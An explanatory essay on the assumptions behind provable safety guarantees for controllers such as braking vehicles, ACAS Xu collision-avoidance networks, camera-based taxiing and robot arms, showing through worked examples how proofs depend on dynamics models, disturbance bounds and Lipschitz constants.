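# The assumptions behind provable AI safety guarantees

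## What a formal safety guarantee says

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical theorem about a system that acts on its surroundings, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot. It has the form "if these assumptions hold, this system stays safe". The methods come from computer science and control theory. Computer scientists have treated safety as a property of programs since 1977, when Leslie Lamport introduced the idea of requiring that certain bad things never happen. The work in control theory goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo gave conditions under which a moving system never leaves a given set of states. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces both histories. Engineers want such theorems because testing cannot prove that a system is safe. A car can be in infinitely many combinations of position and speed, and, as Platzer pointed out in *Dynamic Logics of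 Dynamical Systems* (2012), no finite set of tests covers them.

Learned controllers have made the question more pressing. These are programs, usually neural networks, trained to choose a system's actions from its observations. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) explain in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that a network can learn to serve soft goals such as passenger comfort or energy efficiency, but that it is very hard to show that every one of its decisions is safe. Proposals called guaranteed safe AI would extend theorems of this kind to advanced AI systems.

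### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle driving straight at a wall illustrates the parts of a formal safety guarantee. Its *state* is the list of numbers that determines its situation at one moment, here its distance d from the wall and its speed v. An *action* is something the vehicle can do, here braking with a given force. The *controller* is the rule that determines the action from the state, or from sensor readings of the state. The *dynamics model* is the set of equations that give the next state from the current state and action. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write it as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the action and w(k) is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, here d ≥ 0, which means the vehicle never goes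 through the wall.

The specification alone is a poor guide for the controller. A vehicle 10 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second satisfies d ≥ 0 but is about to crash. The controller therefore needs a *safe set*, a set of allowed states that, according to the dynamics model, it can keep the system inside forever.

Suppose the brakes slow the vehicle at a metres per second squared. Define

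h = d − v²/(2a),

which is the distance that would remain after a full stop. Under full braking, d shrinks at the rate v. The speed falls at the rate a, so the term v²/(2a) shrinks at the rate (2v × a)/(2a), which is also v. The two changes cancel and h stays constant until the vehicle stands still. If h was zero or more when braking began, then d = h + v²/(2a) was never negative on the way, and at rest d equals h. So the states with d ≥ v²/(2a) form a safe set. At v = 20 and a = 8 the vehicle needs 400/16 = 25 metres, and the stop takes two and a half seconds.

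The set is also as large as possible. Braking at less than a lowers h, and no available action raises it, so a vehicle that starts with h below zero will hit the wall whatever its controller does. Platzer gives the same condition for a car approaching a stoplight.

The function h is a *barrier function*. Its sign marks the safe set, and its change over time shows that the system cannot leave. Nagumo's condition applies only at the edge of the set, where h = 0, and requires that h not decrease there. The newer condition that Ames and colleagues present applies throughout the set. It allows h to decrease, but no faster than α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the permitted rate falls to zero as the system nears the edge. If α(h) = h per second and the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, it need not brake at 45 metres. At 35 metres it must brake at 4 metres per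 second squared or more, and at 25 metres it must use the full 8.

A barrier function can make a learned controller safe without anyone understanding the network. The network proposes an action, and a small program passes it through if it meets the condition and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. Without such a filter, someone has to prove a property of the network itself. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes whether some controller could keep the state inside the set (controlled invariance) from whether this particular controller does (forward invariance). The calculation above addresses only controlled invariance, so a network that brakes too late can still leave a set that another controller could stay inside.

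### Assumptions on the left, assumptions in the brackets

Platzer writes guarantees as formulas of the form A → [system] B, which means that from every starting state that satisfies A, every state the system can reach satisfies B. In the stoplight theorem, A requires working brakes and a speed low enough for the remaining distance, the brackets contain the controller and the equations of motion, and B is the statement that the car never passes the light. Teuber and colleagues use the same form for a neural cruise controller and label the formula's parts as initial conditions, controller, environment, and safety constraint.

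Assumptions therefore appear both to the left of the arrow and inside the brackets. Readers can easily overlook those inside the brackets because they look like a description of the car, but "speed falls at the rate a" is as much a premise as anything in A. The *verifier*, a program that checks the proof, treats both kinds alike and confirms that B follows from them. It can be very trustworthy for this job, because a logic of this kind rests on a small number of elementary rules that people need to check only once. But it doesn't check whether the premises are true of the actual car. If one is false, the theorem remains true but doesn't apply to that car.

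The proof about the wall rested on a good deal:

- The brakes deliver exactly a, on every stop, until the vehicle is at rest. If the true figure is lower, 25 metres is too short.
- The controller knows d and v exactly. If the range sensor reads 25 metres when the truth is 24, the vehicle reaches the wall at 4 metres per second. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) observes that if engineers verified a model only for zero measurement noise, a program comparing it with a real system would reject it almost always.
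- Braking starts instantly. Half a second of delay at 20 metres per second uses up 10 metres.
- The wall stays where it is. A wall that keeps advancing reaches a parked vehicle however good the brakes are.
- The vehicle moves in a straight line, is a point without length, and carries a computer that evaluates v²/(2a) correctly.

A proof can replace some of these premises with others. Platzer's theorem assumes that the controller runs at least once every ε seconds, rather than that it reacts instantly. The car may accelerate only if it could speed up for a whole interval and still stop in time. With half a second between decisions and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the distance required grows from 25 metres to 37.8.

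A guarantee for a more realistic system needs a long list of premises. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car on a single-lane highway never collides with the car ahead or behind, however long the trip. The KeYmaera X verifier checked the proof. The premises include a top speed for both cars, no driving backwards, a maximum braking strength for the other car, a minimum braking strength that the controlled car can always reach, a maximum reaction time T, and a starting state from which a crash is still avoidable.

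The team then compared this model with the driving simulator that came with the same case study. In the written specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default set-up, "brake" lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would lower its target to 15 and speed up. The proof was correct but did not apply to this set-up. After the team switched to direct braking, the car crashed in 181 runs of one simulation and 40 of another, even though it made the emergency stop that the theorem shows to be safe. The simulator moves its cars in small time steps, and these crashes disappeared with smaller steps. Prebet and colleagues attributed all the mismatches to the simulator, which the specification supported, but conceded that the model will not always be the correct one.

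The assumptions in a formal guarantee can matter as much as its conclusion. Teuber and colleagues checked neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, with one network for each of eight possible previous advisories. Assuming the other aircraft flies level, they proved two of the networks safe (leaving aside the advisory that reports no conflict) and found unsafe regions in the other six. When they let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found counterexamples for those two networks as well. The proofs were correct for level flight, but a pilot who remembered only that the two networks were "safe" would be wrong about encounters with a climbing or descending aircraft.

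Fulton and Platzer write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* that proof gives confidence "only if reality matches the verified model". *Computational Logic* (2017) treats validating a model as a separate job that complements the proof, with methods that range from professional judgement to systematic testing. It calls the belief that proof makes testing unnecessary a misconception.

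### Deterministic, stochastic and nondeterministic models

A safety guarantee depends heavily on how its model represents what the builder does not know, such as the delay before the brakes take effect. A *deterministic model* gives one next state for each state and action. If it sets the delay at exactly 0.3 seconds, the vehicle at 20 metres per second travels 6 metres during the delay and 25 metres while braking, so it needs 31 metres to stop.

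A *nondeterministic model* lists what may happen next without giving probabilities, so a proof must cover every case. If the delay may be anything from zero to half a second, the proof must hold in the worst case, where the vehicle needs 35 metres. According to *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022), classical verification usually uses nondeterministic models for both the system and its environment.

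A *stochastic model* gives each possible next state a probability. If every delay between zero and half a second is equally likely, a vehicle that starts braking at 34 metres stops in time with probability 0.9. The theorem is then about this probability. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes verification in the stochastic case as computing or bounding the probability that the system meets its specification. Keeping every outcome with a probability above zero and discarding the probabilities turns any stochastic model into a nondeterministic one. *Probabilistic Program Abstractions* (2017) proves that this step preserves soundness in both directions.

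The choice matters most for rare events. In the highway proof, the other car may pick any acceleration within its limits at any moment, so the proof must cover emergency stops as well as steady cruising. The simulator's traffic seldom brakes hard. A network that Prebet and colleagues trained in that traffic crashed in 996 of 1,000 test runs when the car in front made emergency stops and the network's own car had only its minimum braking strength. When a filter derived from the proof overrode the network's unsafe choices, the same test produced no crashes. A nondeterministic proof does not depend on how often an event happens, so it protects against events missing from the training data but also requires the system to prepare for events that may never happen.

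A proof about a physical system needs a *sound over-approximation*, which is a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If every behaviour the model allows is safe, then every real behaviour is safe too. The model does not have to be exact, and no model of a physical system is. The half-second model is sound for a vehicle whose delay is always 0.2 seconds, although it requires 35 metres when 29 would be enough. If a vehicle sometimes takes 0.4 seconds, the exactly-0.3-seconds model is unsound for it, however close the model is on average.

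It is easy to make a model sound if it doesn't have to be useful. A model that allows delays of up to a minute is sound for nearly any car, but under it a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 1,225 metres of clear road. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raises this problem for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and where a model broad enough to be sound would probably produce too many false alarms. Such a broad model also makes a failed proof hard to interpret because, as Samari and colleagues note, failure to find a controller for a sound model does not show that none exists for the real system.

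### Where the assumptions sit

Many proofs about unknown systems depend on a *Lipschitz constant*. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a function if moving the input by any distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. For f(x) = 3x, L is 3, so moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by 0.3.

A function's Lipschitz constant limits how much it can change between two measured points. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) contains a braking proof in which an unknown function of the vehicle's position affects how well it can stop. The proof uses an upper bound on that function that grows at k times the vehicle's speed. The bound remains valid only because the function is assumed to have Lipschitz constant k. If the road changes more sharply than k allows, this step fails, and so does the rest of the proof.

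The assumptions behind a guarantee fall into four groups. The largest covers dynamics and sensing: the equations of motion, the limits on what others may do, and the accuracy of the readings. The second is smoothness, which extends a proof from measured points to the points between them. The third covers randomness, for instance that the system always responds the same way to the same action, or that the samples behind a statistical bound are drawn fairly from the conditions the system will meet. The fourth is that the software and chip correctly execute the mathematical controller the theorem describes. According to *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021), a chip with verified logic behaves as intended only if the factory makes it correctly, somebody installs it correctly, and it receives correct data and the right power.

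## The model of how the system moves and what it senses

A proof about a learned controller usually applies the dynamics model many times. A verification program starts with a set of states, for example every distance between 40 and 41 metres combined with every speed between 19 and 20 metres per second. It computes limits on the actions the controller can choose anywhere in that set. It then applies the dynamics model to every state in the set and every action within those limits to find all the states the system could reach one step later. If none of them is unsafe, the program repeats the procedure from the new set. It stops when it has covered the required time, or when a further step adds no new states.

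The network is a known list of numbers, so a program can compute reliable limits on its actions, but the dynamics model is an assumption. Engineers may treat its equations as exact, allow for a limited disturbance on top of them, or learn the model from measurements and attach a limit on its error.

### Equations treated as exact

The proof about the vehicle and the wall assumed that full braking slows the vehicle by exactly 8 metres per second squared. Suppose the real brakes deliver only 4, because the pads are worn or the road is wet. At 20 metres per second, the controller still starts braking only when the wall is 25 metres away. Braking with a deceleration of a over a distance s lowers v² by 2as, so v² drops from 400 to 400 − 2 × 4 × 25 = 200, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 14 metres per second.

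The barrier function shows where the argument fails. With a = 8, it is h = d − v²/16. During the real stop, d shrinks at the rate v, but v²/16 shrinks at (2v × 4)/16, which is v/2. So h falls at the rate v/2 instead of staying constant, and because it started at zero, it is negative as soon as braking begins. The verifier does not check the figure of 8, so somebody has to confirm it by measuring the brakes.

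Work on learned robot motion has often relied on a similar assumption. Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, point out that many methods prove a learned motion plan stable while assuming a "perfect executor", a low-level controller that follows the plan exactly. Real robots stray from the plan because of delays, outside forces and low-level behaviour that the equations omit. The team adds another controller that estimates the disturbance from the gap between predicted and measured motion and counteracts it. This is meant to keep the robot within a fixed distance of the plan, which is more realistic than requiring it to follow the plan exactly.

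### Equations with a bounded disturbance

A more cautious model of the brakes assumes that speed falls at 6 + w, where w is an unknown number between −2 and 2 that may change at any moment. The proof must now hold for every possible w, which means every braking strength from 4 to 8. In the worst case, the strength is 4 for the whole stop, and the vehicle needs 400/(2 × 4) = 50 metres. A vehicle that brakes at 50 metres is safe with the worn pads, so the proof applies again. It still does not apply on ice, where the strength may be 1 and the vehicle would then need 200 metres.

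| Weakest braking the proof covers | Distance needed from 20 m/s | Speed at the wall if the real strength is 4 | Speed at the wall if the real strength is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 m | 14.1 m/s | 18.7 m/s |
| 4 | 50 m | stops in time | 17.3 m/s |
| 1 | 200 m | stops in time | stops in time |

This robustness limits how fast the vehicle may travel. If fog limits its view to 50 metres of clear road, it may travel at 28 metres per second under a proof that assumes a braking strength of 8, at 20 under one that covers strengths down to 4, and at only 10 under one that covers strengths down to 1. Under the last proof, it must keep to 10 even on dry asphalt, because the model does not distinguish dry roads from icy ones. If w could go as low as −6, the model would allow brakes that do nothing, and only a parked vehicle could be proved safe. Such a guarantee is *vacuous*, meaning true but too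 weak to be useful.

Engineers can regain some speed by adding premises. The controller could plan for a strength of 4 in warm weather and 1 in cold weather. The proof would then also assume that the thermometer works and that no warm road is as slippery as ice.

Measurement errors can have the same kind of limits. Suppose the brakes actually deliver 8 metres per second squared, but the distance reading may be off by 1 metre and the speed reading by 1 metre per second. A speed reading of 20 could then mean a true speed of 21, which needs 441/16 = 27.6 metres to stop. The true distance could also be 1 metre less than the reading, so the controller must brake when the distance reading falls to 28.6 metres.

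In all these cases, the disturbance must never exceed its limit. Tests can show that a limit is too small but not that it is large enough, because a thousand stops with strengths between 5 and 7 do not rule out a strength of 3 on the next one.

*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete list of what such a guarantee requires. The paper presents a supervisor for a robot arm that imitates human movements. It models the acceleration of the arm's tip as the commanded acceleration plus a disturbance no larger than w. Software divides the tip's possible positions and speeds into cells, then finds the cells from which the tip can be steered safely to its goal under any such disturbance. During operation, the supervisor overrides any command from the ordinary controller that could take the tip outside those cells.

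The guarantee depends on five conditions. Two concern the calculation, and a program can check them. The cells must cover everything the model allows, and the sets of safe and goal cells must correctly represent the real regions. The other three concern the robot and the room, which somebody has to inspect. The gap between commanded and actual acceleration must stay within w, the map of obstacles must match the real surroundings once the safety margin is added, and that margin must be wide enough for the shape of the tool.

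In 300 simulated trials, the supervised arm had no collisions and stayed within its speed and acceleration limits, while the comparison method had collisions in 18 per cent. About 4 per cent of the supervised trials still failed, mainly because the arm ran out of time or exceeded its joint limits. Kumar and colleagues trace the joint failures to the model, which describes the tip of the arm but not the joints. The theorem does not cover the joints, so these failures do not contradict it.

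### Models learned from data

A fixed limit on the disturbance has to cover everything the engineers are unsure about at the start, but a learned model can become less conservative as measurements arrive. For example, if early data show only that the braking strength lies between 4 and 8, the vehicle must allow 50 metres to stop. If later data narrow the range to between 5.5 and 6.5, that distance falls to 36.4 metres.

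Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, turn this idea into a theorem. They estimate the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a best estimate μ(z) for each combination z of state and action, together with a measure of uncertainty σ(z) that is larger where data are sparse. Around the estimate they draw a band that contains every function f with

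|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ √β × σ(z) for all z.

The factor √β is the sum of a constant B and a term that grows with the amount of data and the confidence the engineers demand. Under the theorem's assumptions, the true dynamics stay inside the band throughout learning with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ the engineers choose. The controller begins in a set of states already known to be safe. It carries out a plan only if, for every function in the band, the plan respects all the constraints and leads back to a safe set. Each new measurement can narrow the band, which makes more plans available.

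The guarantee depends heavily on the constant B, which engineers must know in advance. B is an upper limit on a mathematical norm that measures roughly how large and how irregular the true function is, so choosing it means making an assumption about smoothness. If the true norm is 10 and someone enters 2, the band is too narrow and the probability 1 − δ is no longer guaranteed. Measurements can show that B is too small, when no function with so small a norm fits them, but they cannot confirm that B is large enough, because the true function may have a narrow dip between two measured points. The theorem also assumes that the noise stays within known limits. The 99 per cent probability that comes with δ = 0.01 does not account for the chance that one of these assumptions is false.

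More data do not help if the model has the wrong form. Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression, a common method, is overconfident when engineers choose the wrong terms for the model. Suppose engineers model braking strength as a function of pedal pressure alone and fit the model to thousands of stops on dry roads. The estimate may settle between 7.9 and 8.1 with high statistical confidence, but the model has no variable for ice. Samari and colleagues say the mismatch between a learned model and the true system is still hard to quantify and that methods for learning nonlinear dynamics have marked limitations.

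### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

A proof can also leave out the dynamics altogether. The best-known example concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for every situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system picks a network based on the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft are no longer separated in height.

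Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. Each network contains 300 units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which units output zero, the calculation is linear and easy to check, but there are 2³⁰⁰ such choices. The Reluplex program searches for an input that violates the property. It temporarily allows units' outputs not to match their inputs, corrects the mismatches one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when it has corrected the same unit repeatedly. In practice the number of nested splits stayed well below 300.

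The team tested ten properties. One was that when the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (a lower score is better). The program proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other 4. Two other properties, that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead, held for all 42 networks tested. Four properties, each tested on a single network, also held. One property failed for 35 networks, in a way the researchers judged acceptable. Another failed for the only network it was tested on, and the program found an input where that network disagreed with the original table. The program ran out of time on the tenth property.

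These are *open-loop* properties, which describe a single calculation by the network. They do not cover where the aircraft will be a second later, so they need no dynamics model, and they cannot rule out a collision. *Closed-loop* verification includes the aircraft's motion and the new advice the network issues as the situation changes. *Reluplex* left open whether following the networks' advice would prevent collisions.

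Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that it would. Their dynamics model makes assumptions favorable to the system. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft turns at exactly the advised rate as soon as it receives the advice. An encounter begins with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart. It counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

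The proof method works backwards from collisions. Bak and Tran divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups, according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft. For each group, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision, and then went back another second. If every path runs out of possible earlier states before reaching the starting distance, no encounter can end in a collision from that group, whereas a path that reaches the starting distance describes a complete encounter that does. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the state to a grid before giving it to the network, so the method proves safety only for a system that rounds in this way.

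The search found collisions in under a minute. When the two researchers replayed these encounters without the rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, which cannot get clear in time even though the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range. In another, the intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the network advises a turn that takes it back in.

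Bak and Tran then tried narrower conditions. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounding is safe under their model. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The system with rounding is not safe at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision at 964.1 feet per second in the original system as well.

The model's favourable simplifications weaken the safety proof for fast aircraft, but not the finding that these networks are unsafe. A collision that happens with perfect sensors and perfect obedience is also possible under any broader model that includes this ideal behaviour. The proof, however, does not cover an intruder that turns or an advisory that takes effect two seconds late, and it checks for collisions only once a second.

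Random testing would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in earlier tests of the system. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, an average batch contained 17 collisions. When the aircraft started with vertical separation, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none. In 150 million simulations with vertical separation, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, far below the 964.1 that the backward search had found.

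Verification programs have become much faster since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this year's competition included the original ACAS Xu properties as 186 separate problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds, and that programs solved many of them in seconds. Progress on closed-loop problems is harder to see in the competition. One benchmark requires a proof that a neural barrier function works for every state in a region, with the dynamics and the controller built into the network under test. It covers nine standard control tasks, but each state has only two to six numbers. A grid over six numbers grows quickly as it gets finer, from a million cells with ten divisions of each number to 64 million with twenty.

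### Models of what a camera shows

A controller that steers by camera is also hard to verify because the proof requires a description of which images are possible in each state. A range finder's error is a single number, and engineers can put a limit on it. But a camera produces thousands of numbers at once, and no simple range of pixel values separates pictures of a runway from everything else.

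*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses one neural network to simulate the camera that supplies images to another. The example is an aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second. The aircraft's state is its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A camera on the wing takes a picture, a network estimates p and θ from it, and a simple rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

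The team trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of a single runway. The generator produces an image from the state and two extra numbers, which stand for whatever differs between pictures taken in the same state, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Feeding the generator's images directly into the controller's network produces one combined network whose input is four numbers instead of an image, so ordinary verification programs can handle it.

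The researchers divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a program found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. The researchers then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

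*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes several simplifications on which the proof depended. The original colour images measured 200 by 360 pixels, but the controller received grey versions of 8 by 16. The first image generator was too complex to verify easily, so Cai, Fan and Bak replaced it with a smaller network trained to imitate it. The proof therefore covers the smaller network, not the first generator or the simulated camera that the first generator imitated.

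Katz and colleagues also narrowed the set of images during the work. Each of the extra numbers originally ran from −1 to 1. From the first verification results, the team found that values near the ends often produced images with unrealistic flaws, so they cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. The change was sensible, but it shows that the people who build the generator decide which images the theorem covers.

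The theorem assumes that the generator is a sound over-approximation of the camera, meaning that in any given state it can produce every image the real camera can take. Katz and colleagues could not prove this and did not claim to. They measured how far each training picture was from the nearest image the generator could make. They did not expect exact matches, so the theorem may not cover even the pictures that trained the generator. Small distances are still encouraging, because the controller probably reacts similarly to two nearly identical images. But they provide no evidence about rain, darkness or another runway, which the training pictures did not include.

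In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built a successor that generates more realistic images and has extra inputs that stand for physical quantities such as lighting. An engineer can then say which lighting conditions a proof covers, which was impossible with the earlier two numbers because they had no direct physical meaning. They call the generator a stochastic world model, although it describes only what a camera would show. The proof treats it as a nondeterministic model, because it uses no probabilities and covers every value in the range at every step.

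They applied their verification method to a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and its camera takes 20 pictures a second. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. Cai, Fan and Bak had studied the same car with an older image generator and grey images, and had left 3,868 cells undecided. With that same generator, the new method decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a crash in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Most of those crashes were unavoidable, because the car can brake at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared. At that rate its stopping distance, v²/(2a), is longer than the distance to the obstacle in about 32 per cent of the starting range.

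With colour images and the new generator, the method had decided over 80 per cent of the cells after 550 hours and had not yet reached most of the rest. This result required a simpler vision network than the one in the original benchmark. The simpler network is much easier to verify, but its distance estimates are off by an average of 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the original. In about ten hours of computing, the method proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with the original.

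The new generator matches the simulator's images more closely than the old one did. Its colour images scored 0.823 for similarity on pictures kept out of training, compared with 0.489 for the earlier colour generator, where 1 means the pictures are identical. But a good score on these pictures does not establish that the generator can produce every possible picture. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". The surrogate is the generator, and the camera here was itself simulated.

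The model of the car's motion is simpler still. It sets the limit on disturbances to zero, so speed falls at exactly 2.53 metres per second squared without braking and 7.93 under full braking. On a wet road where full braking slows the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the theorem would not apply to the car even if the generator reproduced every image perfectly.

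## Smoothness bounds that extend a proof beyond the data

Some methods try to prove safety from recorded data instead of equations of motion. Engineers put the system into many different states and record where it is one step later. But any finite set of records leaves almost every state untested. For example, if engineers measure the braking strength at every metre of a road and get 6 metres per second squared each time, the strength could still be zero halfway between any two readings.

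A Lipschitz constant can rule this out. If the strength changes by at most 2 per metre of road, it is at least 5 everywhere, because no point is more than half a metre from a reading. If it can change by up to 12 per metre, it could still be zero halfway between readings. Samari and colleagues list three main sources of guarantees from data: Lipschitz continuity, statistical sampling, and known structure in the system, such as a response that only increases with the input.

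### A barrier function built from samples

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) construct a barrier function and its safe set from records that each contain a state, an action and the next state. Assumption 1 of their theorem is that the system has a Lipschitz constant L and that the engineers know it. The value they enter for L may be larger than the true constant but not smaller. The records must also be free of noise.

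With two state variables, the method joins the sampled states into triangles, so that every corner is a sample. (With more variables it uses simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalent of triangles.) A program chooses a value W for each corner and lets W vary linearly across each triangle. The safe set consists of the states where W ≤ 0, the opposite sign from the function h in the wall example. At each corner x the program requires

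W(x⁺) − γW(x) + bLc < 0,

where x⁺ is the recorded next state. The number b is an upper limit on the slope of W, and c is the largest distance between two corners of the triangle, counting any difference between their actions as well. The program picks a number γ ≥ 0 for each triangle.

Without the term bLc, the condition would guarantee safety only at the corners. If W(x) is zero or less, so is γW(x), so W(x⁺) must be below zero and the next state stays in the safe set. Inside the safe set, a larger γ makes the condition stricter. With W(x) = −2, the next value must be below −1 if γ = 0.5, but only below zero if γ = 0. Outside the safe set there is nothing to prove, and a large γ makes the condition easy to meet. With W(x) = 3 and γ = 10, the next value can be anything below 30.

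The term bLc extends the condition from the corners to the rest of the triangle. An untested state x inside the triangle is a weighted average of the corners. If the controller applies the same weighted average of the corners' actions, the resulting state-action pair is within a distance c of the one recorded at each corner, so the unknown next state x⁺ is within Lc of each recorded next state. W changes by at most b per unit of distance, so W(x⁺) exceeds W at any recorded next state by at most bLc. Because W is linear on the triangle, γW(x) equals the weighted average of γW at the corners. Averaging the corner conditions therefore gives W(x⁺) − γW(x) < 0 for the untested state too.

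The values of b, c and γ are known, since the program constructs W and the engineers choose where to sample. Only the value of L is a claim about the physical system.

If b = 1, c = 0.1 and L = 2, the margin bLc is 0.2, so a corner where W(x⁺) − γW(x) equals −0.3 passes with 0.1 to spare. But if the true L is 5, the margin should have been 0.5, and the expression can reach −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2 between samples. A state in the supposed safe set may then lead out of it. Checking the records again would not reveal the mistake, because every sampled corner still passes with the margin of 0.2.

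To repair the proof without changing W, the engineers must shrink c to 0.06, so that 5 × 0.06 cancels the 0.3. Reducing the spacing between samples to 0.6 of its previous value in every direction multiplies the number of samples by (1/0.6)ⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions. This factor is about 2.8 in two dimensions and about 460 in twelve.

Entering a very large L as a precaution greatly increases the number of samples needed, for the same reason. With L = 20, the same corner passes only if c is below 0.015, which takes 44 times the original number of samples in two dimensions and nearly 8 billion times as many in twelve.

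Strong and colleagues tested the method on three systems with two state variables. For a linear system without control inputs, they used 441 records and L = 0.5837. For a nonlinear system, they used 10,201 records and L = 4.05, and the safe set was larger than one from a simple model-based method. The third was the linear system with a control input, which they sampled at 441 states with 21 actions each. Its safe set came close to the largest possible one, which they computed separately from the equations.

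The values of L agree with the equations that generated the records. The linear system's matrix stretches distances by at most 0.5837, and differentiating the nonlinear equations gives a maximum of about 4.03. The tests therefore show that the method can find good safe sets when L is valid, but not how someone without the equations would obtain L.

The margin also excludes some safe sets. Strong and colleagues point out that the method works only for sets that are contractive at the boundary, meaning that states on the edge move inwards. The safe set for the vehicle and the wall is not contractive, because a vehicle with h = 0 under full braking keeps h = 0 until it stops. On that edge, W is zero before and after the step, so the expression equals bLc, which is positive however dense the samples are.

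The number of dimensions is another limit. The standard way of dividing a space into simplices becomes difficult beyond 6 dimensions, and recent algorithms reach 17. A robot arm with six joints has 12 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so sampling ten values of each variable would mean checking a trillion states. The method avoids some of these checks by sampling densely only where the condition is hard to satisfy, while older methods that combine samples with a Lipschitz constant need the same density everywhere.

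### What samples reveal about the Lipschitz constant

The theorem needs an upper bound on L, which an estimate from data alone cannot provide. But Strong and colleagues call a known L a reasonable assumption because researchers have proposed many ways to estimate it from data.

Suppose, for example, that a patch of ice 10 centimetres wide lies between two of the road readings of 6, and that braking strength falls steadily to 1 at its centre and then recovers. The strength falls by 5 within 5 centimetres, a slope of 100 per metre, yet every reading is still exactly 6. If the patch is only 1 centimetre wide, the slope is 1,000 per metre. A narrow enough patch would exceed any proposed upper bound on the slope without changing any of the readings. More readings do not help, because they only restrict the patch to a smaller gap, where the same drop is steeper.

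The argument works for any function and any finite set of exact samples. *Functions with average smoothness*, a 2020 paper on learning theory, makes the related point that one pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else.

A common estimator, which goes back to Strongin in 1973, multiplies the steepest slope between any two samples by a safety factor. On the road the steepest measured slope is zero, and so is any multiple of it. When samples are exact, the steepest measured slope cannot exceed the true constant, so it is a lower bound. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, concludes that noisy samples likewise support a lower confidence bound but not an upper one, unless the samples cover every point. Keslin proves that the lower bound approaches the true constant as samples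 accumulate. Relaxing the confidence level makes the bound exceed the true constant more often, and Keslin calls the result an upper bound only "in some sense".

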